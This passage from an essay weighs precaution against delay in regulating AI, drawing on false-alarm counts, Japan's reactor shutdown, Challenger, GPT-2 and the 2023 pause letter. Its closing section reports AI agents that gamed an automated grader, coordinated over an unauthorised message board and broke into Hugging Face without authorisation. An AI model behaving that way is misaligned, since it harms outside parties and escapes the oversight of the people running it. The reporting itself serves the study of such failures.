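Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by limiting how fast the technology grows and revising the limit as evidence arrives. Taxing the company or capping the technology's eventual size would not give a better guarantee. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose itself, given its own information. If the company goes more slowly than that, it probably has bad news that the regulator lacks. The regulator can safely let it slow down, because the company is keener on the technology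 than society is, and anything that worries the company should worry society more.

Among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway through. That matters because a company may ignore a rule it expects the regulator to drop. But the model assumes a single company, no foreign rival, and a regulator that can measure the technology's scale and enforce the limit.

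A rival limits how long anyone can wait for evidence. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) asks whether a government can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year. The one-year limit is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

His answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In his example, again based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The ceiling is about 5 per cent a month for the whole industry. Without safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times.

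If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months at the rate Gan assumes, and the whole task takes about 17 months. The government has 30 months, the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research progressed at less than 57 per cent of the assumed rate, no rule would make it possible to keep both promises.

Gan also describes a plan that does keep them if research proceeds at 69 per cent or more of the assumed rate. Companies spend the first year entirely on safety, then do the development they would have done anyway. Because computing power quadruples in that year, this development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research. At that rate of research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services.

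Slowing AI development can also raise the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's example, if safety research achieves nothing, a rule that makes companies develop AI more slowly raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with each dangerous system. Under his main assumptions, an early pause does better than a late one. But if stronger systems make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later, the best time to start a year's pause moves from the beginning to the tenth month. Bostrom's case for pausing late also relies on safety research becoming more productive as systems get stronger.

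The 75 per cent is far above the AI researchers' median of 10 per cent, and a lower figure would make the same ceiling easier to keep. The more useful result is that a government can't know what a pause will achieve until someone measures how much safety research reduces the risk. The promise is also weaker than it sounds, because a monthly risk just under this ceiling would add up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe over 30 months, though the plan Gan describes stays far below that.

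### When the cost of delay multiplies

In all these models, losses from waiting accumulate at a steady rate. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that losses from acting too late often multiply, while the burdens of early safeguards usually just add up.

Some writers compare AI to an epidemic. If infections double every three days, a government that waits 12 days for better data will face 16 times as many cases, whereas if it closes schools 12 days earlier, students lose 12 days of school. Acting late may also achieve less, because at some point the disease has spread too far to contain. So the case for strong measures can weaken even as evidence of the danger grows.

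AI could behave this way where many systems depend on one another. A fault in a widely used model reaches every product built on it, and a faulty trading tool could set off losses at firms that never used it. Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to act on incomplete evidence, for example by tightening safety standards when red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) produces worrying interim results.

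This is a good argument for some AI risks, but the comparison assumes the harm would spread like a disease. Epidemiologists can measure how fast infections double, and nobody has a similar figure for harm from AI in general. Kolt and colleagues accept that systems working in isolation are probably less dangerous, and that regulators would have to examine each setting separately. The costs of restraint can compound too. A safety test costs roughly the same each time, but a rule that slows economic growth costs more every year, because each year's growth builds on the last.

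### Can an over-reaction be undone?

People who favour early action often argue that a government can lift a needless rule, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe. Extinction is irreversible, but over-reaction may be harder to correct than this argument suggests.

How easily a rule can be changed or revoked depends partly on its type. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act is a law, so it is much harder to change, although Kolt and colleagues note that officials can update some provisions without amending the whole Act. Neither case shows how long a ban on advanced AI would last.

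A mistaken rule may well survive for several reasons. Staff at the agency that enforces it would lose their jobs if the agency closed. Companies that have paid to comply may come to like the rule if it keeps out new competitors. And politicians, like the managers who overspent on the Y2K bug, have an incentive to err on the side of caution, because hardly anyone will blame them if the rule prevents a new medicine from being invented.

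The most serious reason follows from Gans's model. If people can learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it, a ban prevents them from finding out that the ban was unnecessary. If a government mistakenly allows a dangerous technology, the harm will eventually reveal the mistake, provided anyone survives, but a mistaken ban on a safe technology produces no such evidence. Small licensed trials would help, as would deciding beforehand which findings would end the ban.

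Even the prospect of a rule can have lasting effects. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability would be extended. Some of that work may have resumed later, but that would not have made up for the years lost by patients who needed an implant in the meantime.

Restraint doesn't always keep every choice open, because a country that restrains AI may lose its lead and be unable to regain it. Restraint keeps the most choices open when it is short, rivals join in, and researchers use the time to learn something. Going ahead can also close off choices, because nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded.

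### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 several members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, argued that governments should not depart from existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, wrote that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policies.

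People who want to wait for evidence have good reason to worry about rules based on guesses. A legislator who guesses wrong may burden harmless work and miss the real danger. For example, many proposals apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, though computing power can be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from getting that evidence. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. After Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. Companies may also avoid writing dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email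 about a design fault could count against them in court.

Some evidence is also easier to collect. Researchers can quickly check whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in how it describes people is much harder to measure. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect whatever is hard to study. It may also trust a good record too much, as NASA did before the *Challenger* disaster.

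Casper and colleagues also compare recent statements about AI with demands for more evidence from people who resisted action on tobacco and climate change. The quotations are very similar, but the argument rests partly on the motives of the people quoted. Demanding more evidence about tobacco was unreasonable because good evidence already existed. By 1965, the year of the testimony they quote, the US Surgeon General had reported that smoking causes lung cancer. There is no comparable evidence yet that AI will cause a catastrophe.

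They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to technology companies that their article did not disclose. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they don't make it wrong to demand a high standard of evidence.

Their best point is the distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which limit how they do it, mostly by requiring them to test and document their work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Regulators who lack evidence may have reason to postpone a ban, but their ignorance is a reason to require the label now.

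Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures. Developers would have to register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let outsiders do the same, report serious incidents, and document whether they could shut a system down. These measures would preserve option value because they would produce evidence about the risks without stopping the technology.

One objection to requiring paperwork is that it leads to more rules. Casper and colleagues admit that this "regulatory creep" happens and can harm the industry. They answer that policymakers would add rules only if the new information persuaded them, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. This is mostly convincing, but it assumes that policymakers will read the information fairly. They may conclude more from an alarming incident report than it supports, and an agency that collects such reports has some interest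 in finding them alarming.

The two sides are closer on gathering information than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors also want a registry, testing and incident reports, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in this. The group asks for strong evidence only before highly committal policies, which fits the logic of option value because those are the hardest to reverse.

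Legislators still have to decide what counts as evidence. Researchers can measure marginal risk in advance, for instance by testing whether people with an AI system get further in planning an attack than people with a search engine. If legislators insist on evidence that AI has already caused mass casualties, they can't have it until many people have died.

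## How often have warnings about technology been false alarms?

People can already check how earlier warnings about technology turned out. If nearly all of them were false alarms, that would be some reason to expect the same of the warnings about AI.

### Eighty-eight accusations

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published the first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of cases in which governments had ignored signs of danger. The editors had also asked industry representatives for cases in which a government took a precaution that proved unnecessary, but no suitable ones emerged, even though critics of the precautionary principle had filled whole books with such examples. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) checked the critics' examples. *The precautionary principle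 and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) reviewed the results for the agency's second volume.

The researchers searched books, journals and websites for phrases such as "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms". They also interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. In all, they found 88 cases in which someone claimed that regulators had over-reacted. For each case, they looked up what international scientific panels had concluded, or used national bodies or journal articles if no panel had studied it.

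Four cases met both criteria for a "regulatory false positive". Regulators had imposed some measure, such as a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave scientists at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | The danger existed, and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
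| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Scientists are uncertain or disagree | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised the alarm but regulators did not act | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a view of the risk | 7 | Critics looked at one danger and left out others | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Reducing one danger could increase another | Nitrites in bacon |
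| False positive | 4 | Regulators acted against a risk that did not exist | Saccharin |

The worry about nitrites in cured meat led to a cheap and successful precaution, though the critics had called it one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times. Nitrites prevent botulism, but they can also form chemicals in the body that cause cancer. American officials kept nitrites legal but in 1978 ordered producers to use less and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the cancer-causing chemicals and still safe from botulism.

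### The four that passed

Two of the four accepted cases were about technology. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists later found that it probably does not affect people the same way. From the late 1960s until the 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration stopped approving new uses of food irradiation, which kills germs with radiation. Studies had suggested that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young, but later reviews found the food safe to eat.

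The other two were about natural dangers. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more maize because it expected southern corn leaf blight, a plant disease, to ruin the harvest for a second year. The blight came back but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

The last case is the 1976 swine flu. In January of that year, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and scientists believed no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because those people were getting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, at least five times as often as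 everyone else.

Hansen and Tickner count this as a false positive but doubt that it was an over-reaction, given what scientists knew in the spring of 1976. They are right to separate the two questions, though the officials could have handled the uncertainty better. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until an epidemic began. The government's disease control centre worried that distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957, but its advisory committee never openly discussed the idea. Meanwhile, British researchers infected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed even minor symptoms. Storing the vaccine would have let officials wait for evidence like this before deciding whether to use it.

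### What the count can support

In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) objected that the researchers had labelled many uncertain risks as real. He said they treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as fact, and statistical links between a product and a disease as proof that the product caused the disease. By these criteria, even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might explain why the researchers found so few false positives.

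The study's standard of proof also makes it hard to count any alarm as false. A suspected danger stays undecided until scientists are fairly sure it is harmless, which seldom happens. For example, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer. If all 32 undecided cases and all 11 unregulated alarms proved baseless, false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, more than half of the 88 cases.

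Some of the excluded cases were clearly false alarms. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism began with a study of 12 children, and much larger studies found no link. The fear led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children. Hansen and Tickner exclude this case because governments kept recommending the vaccine, so their count covers mistakes by regulators but not by frightened parents.

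They also leave out over-reactions to real dangers. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some mountain forests in the eastern United States, but the count would not show whether a government had spent far too much on preventing it.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". The 88 cases can't support that comparison, because the researchers looked only for false positives, while the agency's first volume had collected only missed warnings. The cases do support a more modest conclusion, that the critics' lists are unreliable. Critics were free to pick their best examples, yet most of those examples were either real dangers or ones that nobody had yet shown to be harmless.

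Many of the examples also came from the same few sources. Twenty-eight of the 88 appear in one report by Lieberman and Kwon. This seems to be an edition of the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), which opens with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians menace the public with imaginary hobgoblins. A report compiled to list unfounded scares will naturally contain many of them.

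### Counting warnings instead of accusations

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University estimated how often alarms are false from a better list, 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971. Another researcher had collected them in the 1970s as controversies rather than as mistakes. According to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book in Resources, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, so about 42 per cent were false alarms. Mazur chose old cases because scientists had since learned enough to change their verdict on many of them.

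Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they came when the news wasn't already full of health scares. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to how likely it was to be true.

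Thirty-one cases are too few to make either rule firm. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, one of the most important of the period, was an exception to both. She wrote as a journalist rather than as a researcher at an institution, and her readers remembered recent alarms about the drug thalidomide, which really was dangerous, and about weedkiller on cranberries.

Whether a warning counts as a false alarm also depends on who is judging. Resources calls the cranberry alarm false, while Hansen and Tickner say the question is still unresolved.

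### Japan's reactor shutdown

Neither count measures how much harm the mistakes did. Economists have tried to measure the harm from Japan's response to the March 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station, where a tsunami led to a meltdown. Within 14 months Japan had stopped producing nuclear power. The danger was real, so the warning was not a false alarm, but the shutdown may have killed more people than the accident did.

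Power companies replaced the reactors with imported coal, gas and oil, which cost more. By the end of 2014, household electricity prices had risen by 38 per cent in the Tokyo region, but by only 15 per cent in Chugoku, which had got just 3 per cent of its power from reactors. The government had to approve every price change, and it did so on the basis of the companies' costs, not of how much electricity people wanted. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, could therefore treat the uneven rise as a natural experiment. They followed Japan's 21 largest cities month by month from 2007 to 2014, and worked in three steps:

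1. They estimated how much less electricity people used when it cost more. A 10 per cent rise in price cut use by about 3 per cent, and the effect was clearest in winter.
2. They estimated how many people die of cold. Compared with a mild day, a day below freezing raised the death rate for the month by about 0.7 per cent.
3. They checked whether cold killed more people when electricity was dearer. It did below freezing, but price made no clear difference in milder weather, as we would expect if people were dying because they had turned down the heating.

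By this estimate, higher electricity prices led to 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. If the effect was the same in the rest of the country, the total was more than 4,500. The evacuation had killed about 1,232 people by March 2015. Nobody had yet attributed a death directly to radiation, though one projection estimated that radiation would eventually kill 130 people.

Neidell and colleagues estimated slightly fewer deaths in the cities than the 1,362 from the evacuation and radiation together. Their claim that the shutdown did more harm than the accident therefore depends on extending the result to the other 72 per cent of the population, whose winters and home heating may be different. They also attribute the whole price rise to the shutdown, but Okinawa had no nuclear power and its prices still rose by 14 per cent, partly because oil was expensive in those years. On the other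 hand, they leave out deaths from air pollution caused by burning more coal and oil.

Closing reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened, so the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the deaths it might have prevented in another accident. That makes the shutdown look worse. Preventing a second accident could justify 4,500 deaths in four years if that accident was certain in that time and more than three times as deadly as the first, or if it was unlikely but far deadlier. Supporters of the shutdown may have had the unlikely but far deadlier accident in mind.

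A later study found a different cause of death. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) reports that government campaigns to save electricity after the accident led people to use less air conditioning, and more of them died, mainly on extremely hot days. The paper attributes most of the fall in electricity use to these campaigns rather than to prices. Both studies could be right, since the earlier one is mainly about cold and this one is mainly about heat. But if the campaigns did much of the harm, Japan could have saved many lives, even with its reactors closed, by telling old people to leave the air conditioning on.

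The economists have since presented their work more carefully. They gave the 2019 version a title that criticised the precautionary principle, and wrote in the summary that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The 2021 version, published in the *Journal of Health Economics*, was titled *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, and its summary left out the comparison. It kept the finding that higher electricity prices led to more deaths in very cold weather, which the data support most directly.

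Neidell and colleagues point out that these deaths go largely unnoticed. No doctor can say that a particular patient died because of the price of electricity, so only a statistical study can detect such deaths.

### The *Challenger* launch

When the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, everyone could see who had died. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned his managers in a memo six months earlier that the seals in the booster rockets could fail and kill the crew. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued against launching in the cold, and the managers at first agreed and formally recommended a delay.

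Price quotes an account that Boisjoly and another engineer gave the American broadcaster NPR a few weeks afterwards. They said George Hardy of NASA told Thiokol he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, a manager of the shuttle programme, asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then put on what the engineers called their "management hats" and told NASA to go ahead.

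Mulloy's question made the precaution sound much more burdensome than it was. The engineers objected only to launching in freezing weather, and NASA could have waited for a warmer day. Japan's shutdown, by contrast, lasted years and affected everyone who paid an electricity bill.

The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger exploded. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers Feynman surveyed thought, there was still a 79 per cent chance that all 24 flights would return safely. If it was 1 in 100,000, the managers' figure and NASA's stated goal, their safe return was almost certain. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' figure as on the engineers', which makes it very weak evidence for the managers' figure. The explosion was much stronger evidence for the engineers' figure, because at least one disaster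 in 25 flights was nearly 900 times as likely on that figure (about 22 per cent) as on the managers' (0.025 per cent).

People tell Boisjoly's story because he was right. Several shuttles flew safely between his first warning and the Challenger disaster. If the programme had ended before that cold-weather launch, his memo might now look like a false alarm. To know how far to trust an engineer who objects to a launch, we would also have to count the objections that came before safe flights, which few people remember.

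### People once feared coffee

Critics of AI warnings often mention old fears that now seem silly. Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee, according to the blogger algon33. The simplest version of the argument is that people once thought coffee was dangerous, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too.

Scott Alexander thinks this is a terrible argument, but he tried to find a version of it that works. In one version, the coffee story proves that warnings can be wrong, which refutes only someone who thinks they never are. It gives little reason to expect any other warning to be wrong, just as one person winning the lottery gives the rest of us little reason to expect to win.

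Someone who mentions coffee may instead want to remind people of many similar mistakes, such as the panic over violent video games. But it is just as easy to list dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. The reminder is useful only if false alarms are more common than missed warnings, which the person has not shown.

The story might also be one piece of evidence among many. Whether it should change our estimate of how often warnings are false then depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose we think it equally likely that 40 per cent or 80 per cent of warnings are false, so our best estimate is 60 per cent. If we pick one past warning at random and it turns out to be false, the estimate should rise to about 67 per cent. But if the speaker went looking for a false alarm and found the one about coffee, the estimate should stay at 60 per cent, because he could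 have found a false alarm in either case.

Alexander admits that people on his own side use the same kind of argument. Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this a good warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But a single mistaken prediction is weak evidence about AI, whether a sceptic or an alarmist made it.

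### Were the doomsayers right?

In the 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right*, algon33 argues instead that many of the old warnings came true. Coffee houses did shelter revolutionaries, and machines put textile workers out of work. Socrates warned that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people today can recite an epic poem.

This is a useful correction, because people who laugh at an old warning often haven't checked what it said. A weaver who feared that a machine would take his job was not raising a false alarm. Some of the other examples are weaker. The essay claims that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works, but offers no evidence.

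It also makes the doomsayers look better by lowering the standard. Most of them predicted both that something would change and that the change would be ruinous, and often only the first prediction was right. algon33 partly concedes this, accepting that the doomsayers got many details wrong and that books, looms and coffee houses were worth having overall.

He adds that this last judgement depends on our values, and that our ancestors might think we had lost a great deal. That is true of poetry and memory, because people who grow up after a change tend to prefer the world they know, which biases them against those who warned about it. But some old warnings can't be defended this way, because they predicted things, such as diseases, that either happened or did not. Human extinction is also different, because no one would be left to prefer the world that followed.

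### Which warnings people remember

Memory can distort the record badly even if nobody is trying to mislead. Suppose that of 100 warnings, 60 are true and 40 are false. If people remember three quarters of the false alarms but only a quarter of the true warnings, they will recall 30 false alarms and 15 true warnings. They will then believe that two thirds of warnings are false, when the real figure is 40 per cent.

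People seem to classify true warnings differently from false ones. A true warning about tobacco becomes part of the history of medicine, and we stop thinking of it as a scare. The researchers who collected the 88 cases searched for terms such as "health scares", which writers mostly use for alarms they think were false. Silly fears also make better stories than sensible ones, which is probably why so many people have heard of the fears about coffee.

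Successful precautions also make true warnings look false, as may have happened with the year 2000 bug. Critics in the 1990s called the damage to the ozone layer a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner classify it as a real risk. Governments had prevented the worst of the damage by restricting the chemicals that caused it.

People often miss the harm from over-reactions too, such as the deaths from higher electricity prices in Japan or the loss of medicines that a needless rule stopped anyone from inventing. A historian can therefore underestimate the harm from too much caution by counting only visible disasters, or the harm from too little by counting only famous scares.

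Every warning of human extinction has been wrong so far, but nobody would be here to count them if one had been right. Their record is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. This does not apply to warnings of smaller disasters, since people would have survived to record those.

### Choosing the reference class

Even with a complete record, the answer would depend largely on which past warnings we chose to compare with the ones about AI.

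| Reference class | Cases | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged needless regulations, as Hansen and Tickner judged them | 88 | 4 | 5% |
| The same cases, if every undecided and every unregulated alarm was false | 88 | 47 | 53% |
| Public alarms about technology and health, 1948–1971, as Mazur judged them | 31 | 13 | 42% |
| Predictions that humanity would soon die out | Not known | All so far | 100% |

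A professor's warning that AI could kill everyone can be compared with more than one class of past warnings. It comes from a scientist at a recognised institution, and Mazur found that such warnings were less likely to be false alarms. It is also a prediction of the end of the world. Each side can therefore choose the comparison that ssupports its view and still have its facts right, which Alexander calls reference class tennis.

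It helps to compare warnings that depend on the same kind of cause. The weavers' experience is relevant to the fear that AI will take people's jobs, because in both cases a machine does work that employers used to pay people to do. It has almost no bearing on whether people could lose control of a superintelligence. *Challenger* is also an imperfect comparison, as Price acknowledges. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part they expected to fail and knew when it would fly, whereas nobody has yet built the AI that people fear most.

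A base rate drawn from small claims is also weak evidence about large ones. Fifty-eight per cent of the alarms Mazur studied were valid, but they were about things like pesticides and drugs. Much less has to go wrong for a drug to harm some patients than for everyone to die, so the 58 per cent figure can't be used as the chance that AI will wipe out humanity.

A high rate of false alarms would not be enough to justify ignoring a warning either. The hypothetical $10 billion precaution has a threshold of 0.5 per cent, so it would be worth taking even if 99 out of 100 warnings of a $10 trillion catastrophe were false.

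## Have the warnings about AI so far been false alarms?

Many of the best-known warnings about AI urged people not to go ahead until the risks had been checked, though critics often treat them as failed predictions. If someone says that nobody should drive a lorry across a bridge until an engineer has inspected it, one lorry crossing safely does not show that they were wrong. They would have been wrong if they had said the bridge would fall on Tuesday and it was still standing on Wednesday. To judge the warnings about AI fairly, we have to check what people claimed and whether anything since then could have contradicted it.

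### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could write several coherent paragraphs about Brexit or Miley Cyrus, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full one. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, helped write it.

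When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, it called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that other researchers could build a copy, but hoped to gain some time for people to discuss what such systems might do. It did not predict that publishing the model would lead to disaster.

Many language researchers were unimpressed. Howard (2019) reported at the time, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, that some said GPT-2 was nothing special and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract publicity.

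OpenAI then released the model in stages. The first public version was 8 per cent of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and larger ones followed in May and August. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also reported a Cornell University study in which 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, after a person had picked out the better samples as a propagandist would. The figure for real articles from the *New York Times* was 83 per cent.

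In November OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing how the model could be used for spam, but no case of anyone using it that way.

So OpenAI was right about how people could misuse GPT-2, but there seems to have been little misuse in those nine months. Withholding the full model probably wasn't the reason, because from August anyone could download a version half the size, whose text readers found almost as credible (6.72 out of 10, compared with 6.91 for the full model). More likely, the model was too unreliable to be worth the trouble, and OpenAI expected more misuse once such systems wrote more coherently. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, since OpenAI admitted that it could not know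 about every threat.

The precaution did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for the largest version of GPT-2, which several groups could build for themselves, and outsiders used the time to study smaller versions. The delay seems at most a mild over-reaction, even though the feared misuse did not appear. The critics who called GPT-2 nothing special may have under-reacted, since four years later thousands of people were asking for a pause because of another model in the same series.

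### The letter of March 2023

That model was GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The institute is a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology. The more than 30,000 people who signed its letter wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the pause to agree on safety rules, and wanted governments to impose a pause if the laboratories refused.

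No laboratory paused after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, as MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) noted. More powerful models came out, civilisation survived, and the letter became a standard example of a false alarm about AI.

But the letter did not predict that anything terrible would happen within six months. It raised its gravest fears as questions, such as "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The institute was also less certain than its critics suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) assumed that AI able to match the best humans at almost any task was possible, and sooner than many expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this."

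The letter did make some claims about the present, saying that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could reliably control. The race continued. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that companies had, if anything, sped up. He also pointed to new rules, including President Biden's executive order and the European Union's AI Act, but he thought the technology had moved faster than the regulators.

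The next generation of models did not cause a catastrophe, so anyone who signed the letter because they expected one was wrong, and a pause would have delayed whatever good those models did. Their safe arrival is much weaker evidence against pausing to write safety rules. Nobody knows whether six months would have produced useful rules, because nobody tried it. The institute's claim that six months was too short for other countries to catch up is also untested.

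But if no quiet year could count against the letter, its defenders can't cite one in its favour either, and the main danger it warned of is as unproven as it was in 2023.

### Help with biological weapons

Aguirre's list of dangers included terrorists using AI to build biological weapons. AI companies and governments have issued similar warnings, mostly because language models do well on written tests. The best models beat experts at questions about laboratory procedures. But making a virus also takes practical skills that are hard to learn from text.

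*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested how much AI helps novices with laboratory work. The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Without being taught any biology, participants had to work out how to do a series of tasks that resembled the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

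The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), so the researchers found no sign that AI helped people finish. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

There were some hints of a smaller benefit. People with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, so AI could also have made success less likely.

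So few people completed the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial like this would have detected the effect only 36 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues' result is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot did not turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence that it gave them no help.

The trial also does not test the more frightening versions of the warning. The participants were beginners, and a trained biologist might get more out of a model because she would notice its mistakes. On the other hand, the participants did not have to find their own materials or set up a laboratory, as a terrorist would. The models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues say that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the greatest harm the best systems could do. Citing the trial to show that today's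 models are safe is the same kind of mistake as citing a high test score to show that they are dangerous.

### Agents that go their own way

For years, researchers warned that AI systems would pursue whatever earned them a good score instead of what people wanted, as Clark's boat did. In a much larger case that came to light in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other people.

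OpenAI had been testing the agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat. They looked for ways to make an automated marking system accept false answers, and attacked Hugging Face as part of that effort, though nobody had told them to attack a real company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

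The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They could not read the enormous records themselves, so they relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to a week, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said that the AI doing the analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

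These limits make it harder to know why the agents behaved as they did, but they cast little doubt on whether the attack happened. OpenAI itself called it the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", and a company has little reason to invent that about its own product. Anthropic and Meta have also reported smaller cases of this kind.

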